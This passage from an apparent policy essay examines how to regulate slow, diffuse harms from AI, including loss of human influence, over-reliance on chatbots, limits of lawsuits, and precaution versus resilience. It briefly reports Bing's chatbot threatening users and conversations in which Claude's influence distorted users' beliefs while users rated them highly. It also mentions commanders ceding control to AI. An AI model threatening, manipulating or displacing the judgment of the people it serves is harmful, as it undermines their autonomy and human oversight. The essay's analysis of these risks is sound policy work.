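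*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first large study of real conversations, concerns individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that users might come to hold false beliefs, adopt judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some, people seemed to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them, or treated Claude as an authority over them. Among conversations that users had rated, the potential for such harm rose over time, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Users also tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they are being harmed.

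Measuring the influence of a whole population is harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people make, and the complexity of legislation. But laws were growing more complex long before AI, and nobody knows what level of any of these measures would be dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that a score depends on whose influence counts and over what. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that military commanders might notice the loss of control only after they had handed over their authority. It suggests following the same institutions over many years, which would at least provide a baseline.

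### Why the old methods have little to hold on to

A cohort study of harm to countries' politics would have only about two hundred subjects, because each country counts as one. Those subjects are not independent, since countries trade with each other, copy each other's laws and use the same few models. The Stack Overflow study worked because two large countries were mostly cut off from ChatGPT, and such unexposed groups are getting rarer. Merewether could describe a scarred lung, while researchers still disagree about what a loss of human influence would consist of.

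A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who has been injured. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered a claim by 8,185 people whom the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. It held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm from the false label, and that the others could not sue over it in federal court. If a false label in a company's files isn't enough, a citizen who feels that her vote counts for less than it used to would have little chance of being allowed to sue.

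Trade unions would lose the most. Coal dust made miners ill, but mines still needed them, so 40,000 men could force a law through by striking. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken unions by giving employers an alternative to human labour. If they are right, the harm would remove the power people need to resist it, and no occupational disease offers a close parallel.

### Acting before proof

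If proof of such harms is likely to come late or never, officials have to decide what they may do without it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they are more likely to catch a model that insults one group than a model that subtly favours another group. The tobacco industry spent years asking for more research, and S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

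"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what a company may do with its systems, from process rules, which make it document and report what it does. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence. The paper lists fifteen process rules, including risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and regular reports on a model's effects after release. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. Of the seven governments compared, only the EU required reports on effects after release, which are probably the most useful of the fifteen for slow harms.

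Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of early restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because AI has no record comparable to the past crashes that insurers use to estimate the risk of a car crash. They also hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. They would rather build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They take the slow harms Kasirzadeh describes seriously, but doubt that these would threaten human survival.

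Opponents' best argument against limits is that they can cause losses nobody sees. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later officials lifted most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. If the restrictions had lasted, few people would have known what they were missing. A ban on companion chatbots could likewise leave some lonely people worse off, and they would not appear in any register.

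The strongest argument against waiting for better evidence is that delay also has unseen victims, and some of the harm is irreversible. Uranium miners kept dying from air they had breathed before the government set a limit. How much this matters for AI depends on how long the harm takes to appear and whether it can be reversed. If a chatbot harms people within weeks and they recover when they stop using it, waiting a year for a good trial would do far less damage than waiting did with radon. But if a generation of doctors never learns to read scans unaided, the effects of a year's delay could last decades.

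The two sides disagree less about the four test cases than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency rules, adverse-event reporting and whistleblower protections. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell points out that their case against restrictions doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI is already causing. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, and that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks too.

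In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski raises a different objection, to treating harm as a risk to be managed at all. Laws of this kind usually assume that a product will be used and only needs fixing. The EU's rules on hiring software, for instance, require a company to test its program for bias but don't address whether software should rank people in the first place. Risk regulation also favours whatever is easy to measure, and Kaminski notes that a safe level of a toxic chemical is easier to set than a standard of fairness. Experts can end up making political choices that look like technical ones. She points out that American law is already more precautionary about medicines and nuclear reactors, which companies may not sell or run until they have shown them to be safe enough.

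Precaution can also go wrong. A 1958 American law banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose, and critics complained when officials applied it to artificial sweeteners that had harmed rats only in very large amounts. Still, the strongest reply to Kaminski is that risk rules can protect people who will never know they were harmed. The woman with sixty refusals can't sue over a ranking she has never seen, but a compulsory bias test might lead to a correction before she applies.

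Kaminski would answer that such a test does nothing for people the software has already turned away. Most risk regulation includes no compensation, and without lawsuits officials also lose a source of information about what went wrong. OSHA's 1972 asbestos standard provided no compensation to insulators who were already ill, and Clarence Borel's widow got her money from a jury.
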